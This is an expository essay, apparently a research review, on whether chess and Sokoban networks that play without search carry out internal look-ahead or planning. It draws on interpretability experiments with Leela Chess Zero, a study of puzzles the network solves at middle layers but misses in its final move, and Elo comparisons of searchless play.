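After 2,000 training steps, the network's accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 chess puzzles and from 77% to 81% on forced mates in four moves. Playing strength improved much less. The highest-rated version with this penalty gained about 17 Elo and beat the original by 361 wins to 321, with 318 draws. Miłosz and colleagues warn that the 17 Elo figure is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the best of many versions they tried.

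The new training mostly changed the network's choices to moves that the original version had nearly chosen. The original had picked a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, and the new version corrected 1,595 of these. It corrected about 41% of the cases where the original had given the right move a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 cases where that probability was below 0.05.

The last stage of training rewarded moves for improving the network's own expected result, which makes it harder to describe the policy as just a record of a search's outputs. However, the change was small, and it could only promote moves that were still plausible candidates after the earlier training to imitate search.

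### Whether a compressed planner keeps its purpose

One argument is that compressing a planner into a network makes it faster and less accurate but doesn't change its purpose. If the policy head gives a move a probability of 0.9, that is because searches that compared outcomes kept choosing similar moves. If those searches had favored losing outcomes, the same training procedure would have produced different weights. Similarly, a chess master in a one-minute game plays most moves without calculating but is still trying to win.

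Relying on history proves too much, because a tic-tac-toe table filled in by a minimax program has the same kind of history, and few people would say that the table is trying to win. The defender can answer that a network, unlike a table, generalizes. The Hex apprentice matched its expert's results while often choosing different moves, so it must have learned some of what makes a move good. The contrast between network and table resembles Block's distinction between a machine with general methods of its own and one that replays its programmers' answers.

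But a network can generalize without having a goal. It might learn to attack an exposed king, and do so correctly in thousands of new positions, even if nothing in the network connects the attack to winning.

This is close to Millidge's picture, in which amortized agents "repeat and generalize" behaviour that led to reward in the past. All the optimization took place during training, so how well the network plays in a new situation depends entirely on how well it generalizes. The comparison with the chess master also fails here, because the raw network has no slower mode to switch to. A master who notices something strange can stop and calculate, and would play differently on hearing that checkmate now loses. Millidge notes that people switch between the two modes as a task requires, while systems like AlphaGo use them in a fixed arrangement.

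A comparison by Miłosz and colleagues gives this side some support. They trained another copy of Chessformer directly on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, well above that of any self-play version, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo. If everything the network had learned served the purpose of winning, better tactics should have helped it win. The network looks more like a set of responses that training can improve in one kind of position while making them worse in another.

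This evidence isn't decisive, though. Every position in a puzzle collection has a winning solution, so the training may have taught the network to look for brilliant moves where there are none. A person who studied only puzzles might develop the same habit and still be trying to win.

Ratings don't help much either. AlexMennen (2018) observes in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people often judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating its ability from its goal.

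The two sides partly mean different things by "purpose". One meaning is what something was selected to do, and in that sense the network has inherited a purpose, as has the table. The other is a present ability to choose actions for their results, which a system can lack even if it has inherited a purpose in the first sense. The second meaning is much more useful for predicting what a system will do when conditions change, and by that standard a network that only recognizes patterns does not have the goal of winning.

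Millidge suggests that trained networks may do more than recognize patterns. For some problems, the best way for a network to predict the solution may be to work it out, so training could produce a direct optimizer inside an amortized one. Millidge is quite unsure, but thinks current designs make a powerful direct optimizer unlikely because a forward pass has a fixed length and cannot loop or branch as a tree search does. The fixed length limits how far ahead a network could look, but a few moves would still be possible.

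## Evidence of look-ahead inside chess networks

A forward pass could compute a few moves of look-ahead because each of its many layers can build on the results of earlier ones. For example, one layer might detect that a capture is possible, a later one that the capture would open a line for a rook, and a third that the rook could then give checkmate.

Training can favor look-ahead within the network's layers, because the network learns to predict how the search divides its visits among moves. In a quiet position, general knowledge of good play may be enough for this prediction. But when the search finds that a knight sacrifice forces mate, the most reliable way to predict its result may be to work through the same moves.

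A chess network might play well without look-ahead by using a very large collection of rules of thumb. For example, a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, has a recognisable shape, so a network could learn to play forks without representing the moves that follow.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internal calculations of a Leela Chess Zero network to find out whether it looks ahead or plays well by other means. They could not determine this from its playing strength. A program that used only a Leela policy network, without search, reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Human players that strong calculate ahead, but a network may not need to.

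The team concluded that the network looks ahead in some positions, but avoided the word "search". In a post about the work, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead, which means representing future moves along one line and using them to choose the present move, from search, which also involves comparing several lines. If a network followed a single promising line and fell back on some safe move when that line failed, Jenner would call that look-ahead but arguably not search.

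### The network and the puzzles

The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Its developers trained it to match the results of searches guided by an earlier network. Miłosz and colleagues worked with a larger and newer relative, BT4. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), BT4 won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100, using one forward pass per move.

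Both networks are transformers that keep a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares (768 numbers per square in Jenner's version). In each layer, components called attention heads carry information between squares. After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

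They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning first move and comes with its principal variation. They then applied three filters:

1. A much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less. This removed puzzles that simple patterns can solve.
2. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%.
3. The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear continuation to look for.

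About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece there. So the experiments concern hard, forcing tactics, and Jenner's impression is that the mechanisms found are much rarer in random positions. The second filter also excludes the puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), where the same network appears to find the winning move internally but then plays another.

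In one puzzle, Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6, giving check, and Black's only reply is to take it with the pawn. That opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move to h4 is the third.

### Replacing what the network stores on a square

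The first technique, activation patching, tests whether the network's output depends on information stored in a particular place. It needs a second board, almost the same as the first, on which the winning move no longer works. In the example, the boards differ on h6, which must be empty for a rook on h4 to attack the king.

The experimenters run the network on both boards. Then they run it on the original board again, but at one layer they replace the numbers for one square with those from the altered board. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, the original numbers must have carried information the network needed.

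The experiment can reveal look-ahead only if the change to the board does not spoil the knight move for an obvious reason, as an extra black pawn attacking g6 would. The team's program therefore tried a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly affected how the weak network rated that move. From these it chose the one that altered the weak network's output least.

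In the early layers, replacing the numbers for h6 has the largest effect because the boards differ only there. In the late layers, the most important square is g6 because the score of the knight move depends on it. In the middle layers, however, it is h4, where the rook will land two turns later.

The same pattern appears across the whole set of puzzles. The team measured effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, replacing the numbers for the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares not involved in the alteration, the first move or the third move, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% to about 37%.

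The square where the opponent's reply landed was not comparably important, even when it differed from the square where the first move landed. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The replies may have been too obvious to matter, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

### Removing a single number

If the network stores information about the rook on h4, that information has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. Each attention head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much information each square receives from each other square. When the team patched the network's 360 heads individually, one stood out, which they call L12H12 for its layer and its number within the layer.

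In about 30% of the puzzles, the largest weight in this head's table carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time".

They set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, which would be enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect from one attention weight is remarkable because a forward pass involves about 1.5 million of them.

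In most puzzles, though, removing the weight had a smaller effect. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 weights together matter more than this one. L12H12 seems to be specialised for sacrifices, and it can only be part of the explanation.

Another experiment used attention heads that match how pieces move. The team identified 22 heads whose large weights connect squares a knight's move apart, and found 27 similar heads for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook that will land on h4 will attack other squares from there, and the rook heads could be how the network takes that into account. To test this, the team blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would move there. They still let information flow back to the piece's starting square so that the network could represent the move itself.

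The test used puzzles with more than three moves, in which the third move still has consequences to work out. In 60% of them, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece or blocking a random square made little difference. This is probably the study's most direct evidence of look-ahead, because the blocked information concerns what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached.

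### Reading out the third move

A probe is a small separate program that learns to read some fact from a network's internal numbers. Jenner and colleagues trained one to identify the third move's landing square, given the first move's. For each square y, the probe computes

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

Here h_y is the network's list of numbers for square y, and h_1 is the list for the square where the first move lands. Training the probe sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. A standard formula turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The team chose this form because L12H12 computes its attention weights in much the same way.

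In the example, the probe receives the numbers for g6 and has to pick h4 out of the 64 squares. The team trained probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The probes applied after layer 12 picked the correct square 92% of the time.

A flexible enough probe might solve the puzzle itself, using the network only to find where the pieces are. To check, the team trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. It was right only 15% of the time, so most of the 92% accuracy must come from what Leela learned. The choice of puzzles also helped, because each had a single clear continuation and Leela always chose the right first move.

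A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the network might not use it. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview by Filan, Jenner says that the probe result would be hard to interpret by itself. Removing what the probe reads often makes the network play worse, but so do other changes of similar size. The patching and attention experiments show that something affects the choice of move, but calling it look-ahead takes some interpretation. The case for look-ahead depends on all of these results supporting the same conclusion.

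The evidence also depends on averages across puzzles, and some puzzles showed no effect even after the filtering. Jenner could explain many of these individually but accepts that sceptics may not find the explanations convincing. He guesses that the network does some look-ahead in every position, but that it often makes no difference because simpler rules already give the right move.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

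*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes the opponent's turns and the move about to be played, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The probes became less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were only slightly better than probes on a random network. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and that this is close to its limit.

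The results also depended heavily on the kind of position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which of the three moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has much influence. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in lines that don't.

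A single general look-ahead procedure would presumably work in much the same way in all these positions. The network does show some generality, however, because L12H12 responds to similar patterns of captures whether they occur at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. The network therefore seems to reuse the same machinery for different points in the future, which is more efficient than learning each long combination separately.

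Cruz then looked for evidence that the network considers more than one line. In 609 of about four million puzzles, Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and each move had a clear continuation. In these puzzles, patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other.

So the network handles information about the later moves of two lines in one forward pass. It is less clear whether it compares the lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that reduces the network's support for B will raise the probability of A. Two separate pattern detectors, each supporting its own first move, could produce the same result. The effects were also smaller than in the puzzles with one line, and the groups Cruz analysed contained 36 to 111 puzzles each.

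Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test that bears more directly on whether the network compares moves. It used puzzles in which two different first moves both lead to checkmate. When the team interfered with one of these moves, the network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. One would expect this from a system that values a position by its best available option, as minimax does. But the team tried only a few positions, because they had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles.

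Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines. The published experiments make internal search plausible without establishing it.

Even internal search would not show that the network represents the goal of winning. Jenner says the experiments do not distinguish between a network that starts from an attractive checkmate and works out how to prepare it and one that goes through its possible moves and evaluates what follows each. He also points out that a chess network could search using many chess-specific rules without explicitly representing winning anywhere. When a commenter suggested using such methods to forecast an AI's plans, Jenner replied that one could not tell from the results whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something that usually goes along with winning.

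Jenner also thinks Leela is unlikely to contain a general search procedure that someone could redirect to a new goal. Cruz's results suggest that some of its machinery deals specifically with checkmate. If so, its look-ahead might still lead towards mate in the variant where mate loses. By the mechanism criterion, the raw network has something like planning, but these experiments did not find a represented goal.

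### The pattern-recognition objection

In the comments on Jenner's post, a chess player who writes on the forum LessWrong as p.b. offered another explanation of the g6 puzzle. The network could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn that the move fails if Black has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2 that guards h4. The network would then recognise a pattern that extends over several moves without following the moves one by one.

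A network that recognizes multi-move patterns without looking ahead would also need to store whether a rook can safely land on h4, so patching h4 would damage its answer and a probe could find the third move there. According to p.b., the methods Jenner and colleagues used cannot in principle separate look-ahead from recognition of multi-move patterns, because both need the same information. Cruz also admits being unable to distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

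A network that follows the line and one that recognises patterns would deal differently with something new. Suppose no training game had included a bishop blocking this particular mate. The network that follows the line could still find the block, since it would reach the position with the rook on h4 and apply its general knowledge of how bishops move. The network that recognises patterns would recommend the sacrifice and lose a knight.

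Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between recognizing patterns and running a general algorithm. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for their mirror image as well, or for any rook mate that a bishop can block. It could also learn more generally that the pawn on h7 cannot safely leave its file, which would help with sacrifices by other pieces too. Enough steps like these gradually turn pattern recognition into a general algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle and thinks the attention heads support this, because the same heads help in a broad range of positions.

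p.b. then tested the network on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games and so put more strain on memorised patterns. Starting from nearly 194,000 problems on the website of a German association for chess composition, p.b. narrowed them down to 1,895 with normal rules and exactly one winning move. Without search, Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half.

These positions are all forced wins for White, so a network that had followed the winning line should put White's winning chances close to 100%. In the mating problems, Leela's estimate averaged around 40% when it found the first move and around 30% when it didn't. If White was far behind in material, the average fell to about zero even when Leela found the first move. p.b. concluded that Leela often picks the right move because the position looks promising, without having found the mate.

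Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones overall, whereas a player who calculates should find longer lines harder. But p.b. suggests that short problems tend to have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to do something clever. If so, the comparison mixes the effects of length and surprise, and is weak evidence about look-ahead. The low winning estimates are stronger evidence.

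Jenner answered that the problems were too hard. In many of them, the first move might be a natural one to try, so Leela could get it right partly by luck. The Lichess puzzles were filtered with a weak network for this reason. If the weak network misses a move that Leela finds, Leela has probably picked up something less obvious. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected critics to object that it would select puzzles that are hard specifically for networks.

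In the final version of their study, Jenner and colleagues repeated their patching and attention experiments with the value head's estimate of winning in place of the move probabilities, and the results were similar. Disabling L12H12, for example, lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49 on average, enough to reduce a 50% chance to about 38%. This limits how far p.b.'s finding extends. The value estimate does depend on information about future moves in the Lichess puzzles, though in composed problems the network may not find the line at all.

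p.b. and Jenner disagreed less by the end. p.b. accepted that the results would also fit a network that relies mostly on pattern recognition and is occasionally helped by look-ahead, but thought they ruled out a substantial role for deliberate calculation. Jenner did not think the results ruled anything out, but he conceded that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns.

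p.b. also proposed an experiment that is close to a devaluation test. In a helpmate, a kind of composed problem, both sides cooperate to get one king mated. If Leela had a general ability to look ahead, a little extra training should adapt it to this new purpose, whereas patterns from competitive play would be of little use. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition than to search. The outcome would therefore be hard to interpret unless the experimenters also looked at how the network had adapted.

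### Planning without a search to copy: Sokoban

Researchers understand planning more fully in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game by reward alone, with no tree search and no model of the rules. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels.

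A recurrent network that plays Sokoban solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, as a planner should. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that this benefit appears within the first 70 million training steps. Guez and colleagues judged planning by this kind of behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that copies a planner almost perfectly, and the same question applies to AlphaZero's policy head.

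Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The combined predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the team made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate.

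In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which leaves room for another route. If two routes for the same box compete, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. When the team removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

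This is direct evidence of a network choosing between alternatives, which the chess experiments lack. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They argue that the strength of a route's signal works as a learned measure of value, although it does not quite match the reward. The player loses 0.1 points with each step, but the signal includes no penalty for a route's length. The network still tends to choose shorter routes because they connect to the target sooner.

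The Sokoban results make it more plausible that a chess network plans, since they show that training can produce a planner even without a search to imitate. But they do not show that Leela plans. The Sokoban network has no opponent to predict, can apply the same layers repeatedly, and can keep working on a plan over many moves. Leela makes one pass through 15 different layers and starts afresh at every move.

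The experimenters also had more control over the Sokoban network's plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activations to represent the long route. Depending on the layer they changed, the network then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with about 30% when they made random changes of similar size. Jenner and colleagues could stop Leela from choosing the right move, but they did not show that inserting a different future move made Leela play towards it.

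## When the network finds the winning move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in puzzles that Leela solves, where the line it follows and the move it chooses agree. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles where the same network ranks the winning move first partway through the forward pass but not at the end. They first titled the paper *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, then expanded it and renamed it *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

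### Reading a move from every layer

Their main tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for language models. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, which in Leela is 768 numbers for each square. Normally the policy head reads this total only after the last layer. To apply the lens at layer 6, Sandmann and colleagues remove everything the later layers would add and give the policy head the resulting total. Leela also rescales the total after each addition, and they keep the later rescaling steps.

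The 15 layers are numbered from 0, so the last is layer 14, and the attention head L12H12 is two layers before it. The team had the layers play each other, always choosing the top move. Layer 0 had an Elo rating of 609, layer 11 had 1117 and layer 13 had 1670. The full network had 2268, so the last layer adds almost 600 Elo.

The lens has known weaknesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a middle layer may store information in a form the output stage cannot read properly, and that a lens reading alone is not causal evidence. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top prediction. A middle layer may therefore give a poor reading even when it holds the relevant information. It may also give a correct reading by chance, since a layer that favours captures will be right whenever the solution is a capture.

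### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. They filtered the same Lichess collection for hard puzzles with forcing lines, much as Jenner's team had, but they required Leela to give more than 50% probability only to the solver's later moves. Leela could therefore finish the combination once the first move was played for it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which the team compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that Leela solves.

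In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The capture gives check but allows White's king to take the queen. Every other move loses. The table shows the lens readings for four of Black's moves.

| Black's move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 0.5% | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
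| Queen takes h2 | 0.5% | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The 45.7% at layer 0 probably has little to do with look-ahead. That layer seems to favour captures in general, because it also gives 52% to Black's three other queen captures, all of which are hopeless. At layer 12, where L12H12 brings in information about later moves, the winning move rises to 88% and the capture on h2 falls to nearly zero. The last two layers then reverse this result, and the network retreats its queen to c8, a move that had 0.1% at layer 12.

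If the experimenters play each move and show the network the new position, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

These ratings come from separate forward passes on later positions, so they do not show that the network recognises the win while it is choosing. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives Black a 96% chance of losing. Its average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. The 21.6% is close to what one would get by weighting the value after each legal move by the policy's probability for that move:

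Σ π(m) · V(position after m) = 23.0%

Here π(m) is the probability of move m, and V is the value head's estimate of the player's chance of winning. So the value head seems to predict how the game will go given how the network plays, including its tendency to miss the winning move.

The last layer is responsible in about 44% of the forgotten puzzles, where the correct move still leads after layer 13. In the others, the correct move has already lost its lead by then.

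The team found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they checked, but ran their causal experiments on only one. They say they cannot tell whether the effect comes from chess or from the way these networks rescale their running totals. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small language model, where the right answer can be read from the middle layers but misleading examples in the prompt then override it.

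### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments on them.

Look-ahead still seems to operate in the puzzles the network gets wrong. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by a larger amount than 95% of patches to random squares. In 61.6% of cases, removing the one weight in head L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first move's did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the mate-in-two, removing that weight cut the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Information about the later moves therefore still raised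 the winning move's probability, but not enough for the network to play it.

It is harder to show that the middle layers had the right move because of look-ahead. The team took 2,068 puzzles that passed the patching test and in which the right move still led at layer 13. Removing the single L12H12 weight took away that lead in 29.9% of them, and also removing the corresponding weight in a layer-13 head raised this to 44.4%. Removing the other 4,095 L12H12 weights instead took away the lead in 9.8%.

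These are minimum figures, because the same information could reach the first move's square by other routes. But many of the puzzles may have a simpler explanation. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and a middle layer biased toward such moves could rank the right one first without calculating the moves that follow. The objection that these methods cannot distinguish look-ahead from recognition of multi-move patterns also applies here.

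### A learned preference for safe play

The network replaces the right move with a quiet one in 68.3% of forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safe moves. To measure it, they borrowed scoring formulas from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand. It has separate scores for things like king safety and threats. For a score c, a layer's preference is

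Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

where π(m) is the probability the lens reads for move m at that layer. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 50 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them 80% and 20% has a preference of −38, and one that gives them 30% and 70% has a preference of −8. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the later layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and away from attacking moves.

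This is only a correlation, so the team also changed the network's activations, a technique called steering. They calculated which small change to the 768 numbers would most increase the full network's preference for a given score, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added or subtracted this change on all 64 squares at one layer.

The best setting, applied at layer 13, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the team had not used to choose the setting. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

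Weakening the preference for safety brings many of the right moves back. But with the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering does more than restore lost solutions. Aggressive play helps in puzzles, so a more aggressive network should do better on them anyway. The threat score seems to do more than mark captures and checks. The team found that scores which track such moves tend to steer better, but the threat score worked better than this alone would predict.

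They say they do not know how the network implements its caution. Stockfish's scores are also only stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and the comparison covers only positions one move apart.

### How search recovers the move

The policy head learned to copy search results, so the training search might have taught it to avoid these moves. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had generated the network's training data. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

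So the network would have learned to play the right move if these positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did. It seems to have learned caution from other positions, where caution was useful, and wrongly applied it to these.

Search during play also recovers the right move. The team ran Leela's engine with its default settings and different limits on the number of positions in the search tree. They compared the normal network with a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13. The value head used the full network in both. With a limit of one position, the engine does no search and plays the policy's top move.

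| Puzzles | Source of move probabilities | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

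In forgotten puzzles, the final layer makes the search slower to find the right move. In solved puzzles it helps, mostly when there is little or no search. The 0% and 100% in the first column follow from how the team defined the two groups, so they don't measure how often the final layer is right.

The mate-in-two shows why so little search can be enough. Under AlphaGo Zero's selection rule, where an untried move starts with an average value of 0, the first three simulations would try queen to c8, queen to d7 and rook to d7, the moves with the highest priors. Each would get a value of about −0.99. The fourth simulation would try the capture on f1, which has the next highest prior, and get a value close to +1. The following simulations would keep returning to that move. Leela's default settings give untried moves a lower starting value, so the search usually takes longer to try moves with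 low priors.

This works because the value head usually rates the position as winning once the capture has been played. In the 0.6% of puzzles where the training search missed the solution, the value head mostly rated the position after the right move as losing. KataGo's trouble with cyclic attacks is much harder to fix by searching, because the program still predicts a win until shortly before its stones are captured. The forgotten puzzles therefore fit Gwern's cache argument well, because the network's policy is wrong and the search corrects it with little computation.

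### Having look-ahead and being governed by it

A network can look ahead without this determining which move it plays. In the forgotten puzzles, information about later moves is present and affects the probabilities, yet the network doesn't play the winning move. The mechanism criterion requires a system to carry out its plans as well as make them, and evidence of look-ahead, even causal evidence, shows at most that the system makes plans.

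In the earlier experiments on solved puzzles, removing information about the third move damaged the network's answer, so look-ahead contributed to the choice. But the network had no strong competing preference there. Finding out what governs its play requires positions where look-ahead and learned caution favor different moves. In the forgotten puzzles, the network plays the cautious move, but in some of the solved puzzles it chose the move favored by look-ahead. In one, a bishop sacrifice had a probability of less than 2% through layer 5 and finished with 93%, ahead of a simple capture that had led in the early layers.

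One could defend the raw network by arguing that forgotten puzzles are unusual. Puzzles often have a surprising winning move, while in ordinary games most moves that give up a queen are blunders. On this view, avoiding such moves is part of how the network wins games, and a strong human player may also see a sacrifice, distrust it and play something solid.

The evidence supports much of this reply. The last layer adds nearly 600 Elo, which would be surprising if it mainly suppressed good moves. The steering results imply that only about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles were forgotten ones. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a related network on puzzle solutions, it solved more puzzles but became much weaker at chess. In some forgotten puzzles, the cautious choice is also reasonable. In one, a winning rook sacrifice reaches 88% at layer 10 and ends at 12%, but the rook check that replaces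 it leaves the game about even, according to Stockfish.

So the final layers generally help the network win. Their caution could still be a habit that training instilled because it usually helps, and that the network applies whether or not it helps in the current position. The mate-in-two looks more like a habit. Black is losing badly and has almost nothing left to protect, so a player choosing moves for their results would take the one chance to win, but the raw network retreats its queen. In 92% of forgotten puzzles, the full player finds the winning move by searching a tree of only 128 positions.

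## What changes when search is removed during play

A network that plays without search could lose playing strength, adaptation or persistence. Playing strength is how often it wins ordinary games, adaptation is how well it copes with situations its training did not cover, and persistence is whether it keeps working towards the end of the game until it gets there. These losses don't all bear on whether the network has a goal. A program that plays worse chess may still be trying to win, but it is much harder to say that of a program that reaches a completely winning position and then makes aimless moves.

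"Without search" also covers two kinds of player. The raw network makes one forward pass and plays its top move. A value player tries each legal move on a simulated board, scores each result with the value head, and plays the move with the best score, so it compares what its options lead to, though only one move ahead. Researchers often call both searchless, but Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe the value player as emulating a depth-one search.

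### Playing strength

In the best-known measurement, from 2017, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between Go programs with five seconds a move and entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network as a separate player. The full program, with search, had an Elo rating of 5,185, and the raw network had 3,055. Taken literally, that gap of 2,130 means the raw network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

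The raw network was still a strong Go player, rated only 89 Elo below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, even though that version searched during play, using 176 graphics processors. With that gap, the raw network should score a little over a third of the points in games between them. In the LessWrong forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search*, someone asked whether such a network plays like a professional, an amateur or a child, and one reply used this comparison to place it at or close to professional level.

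For chess, the most useful comparison comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which tested how much of a searching program's skill a network could learn. The DeepMind team took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimated chances of winning. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the transformer predicts the chance of winning for each legal move and plays the one with the highest.

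The team entered this transformer in a tournament with AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without search. Monroe and Chalmers have since tested a newer Leela network with about 240 million parameters, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested another, the 191-million-parameter model that Miłosz and colleagues later tried to improve. Both papers fixed the DeepMind transformer's rating at 2299, so the ratings in the rows below are roughly comparable.

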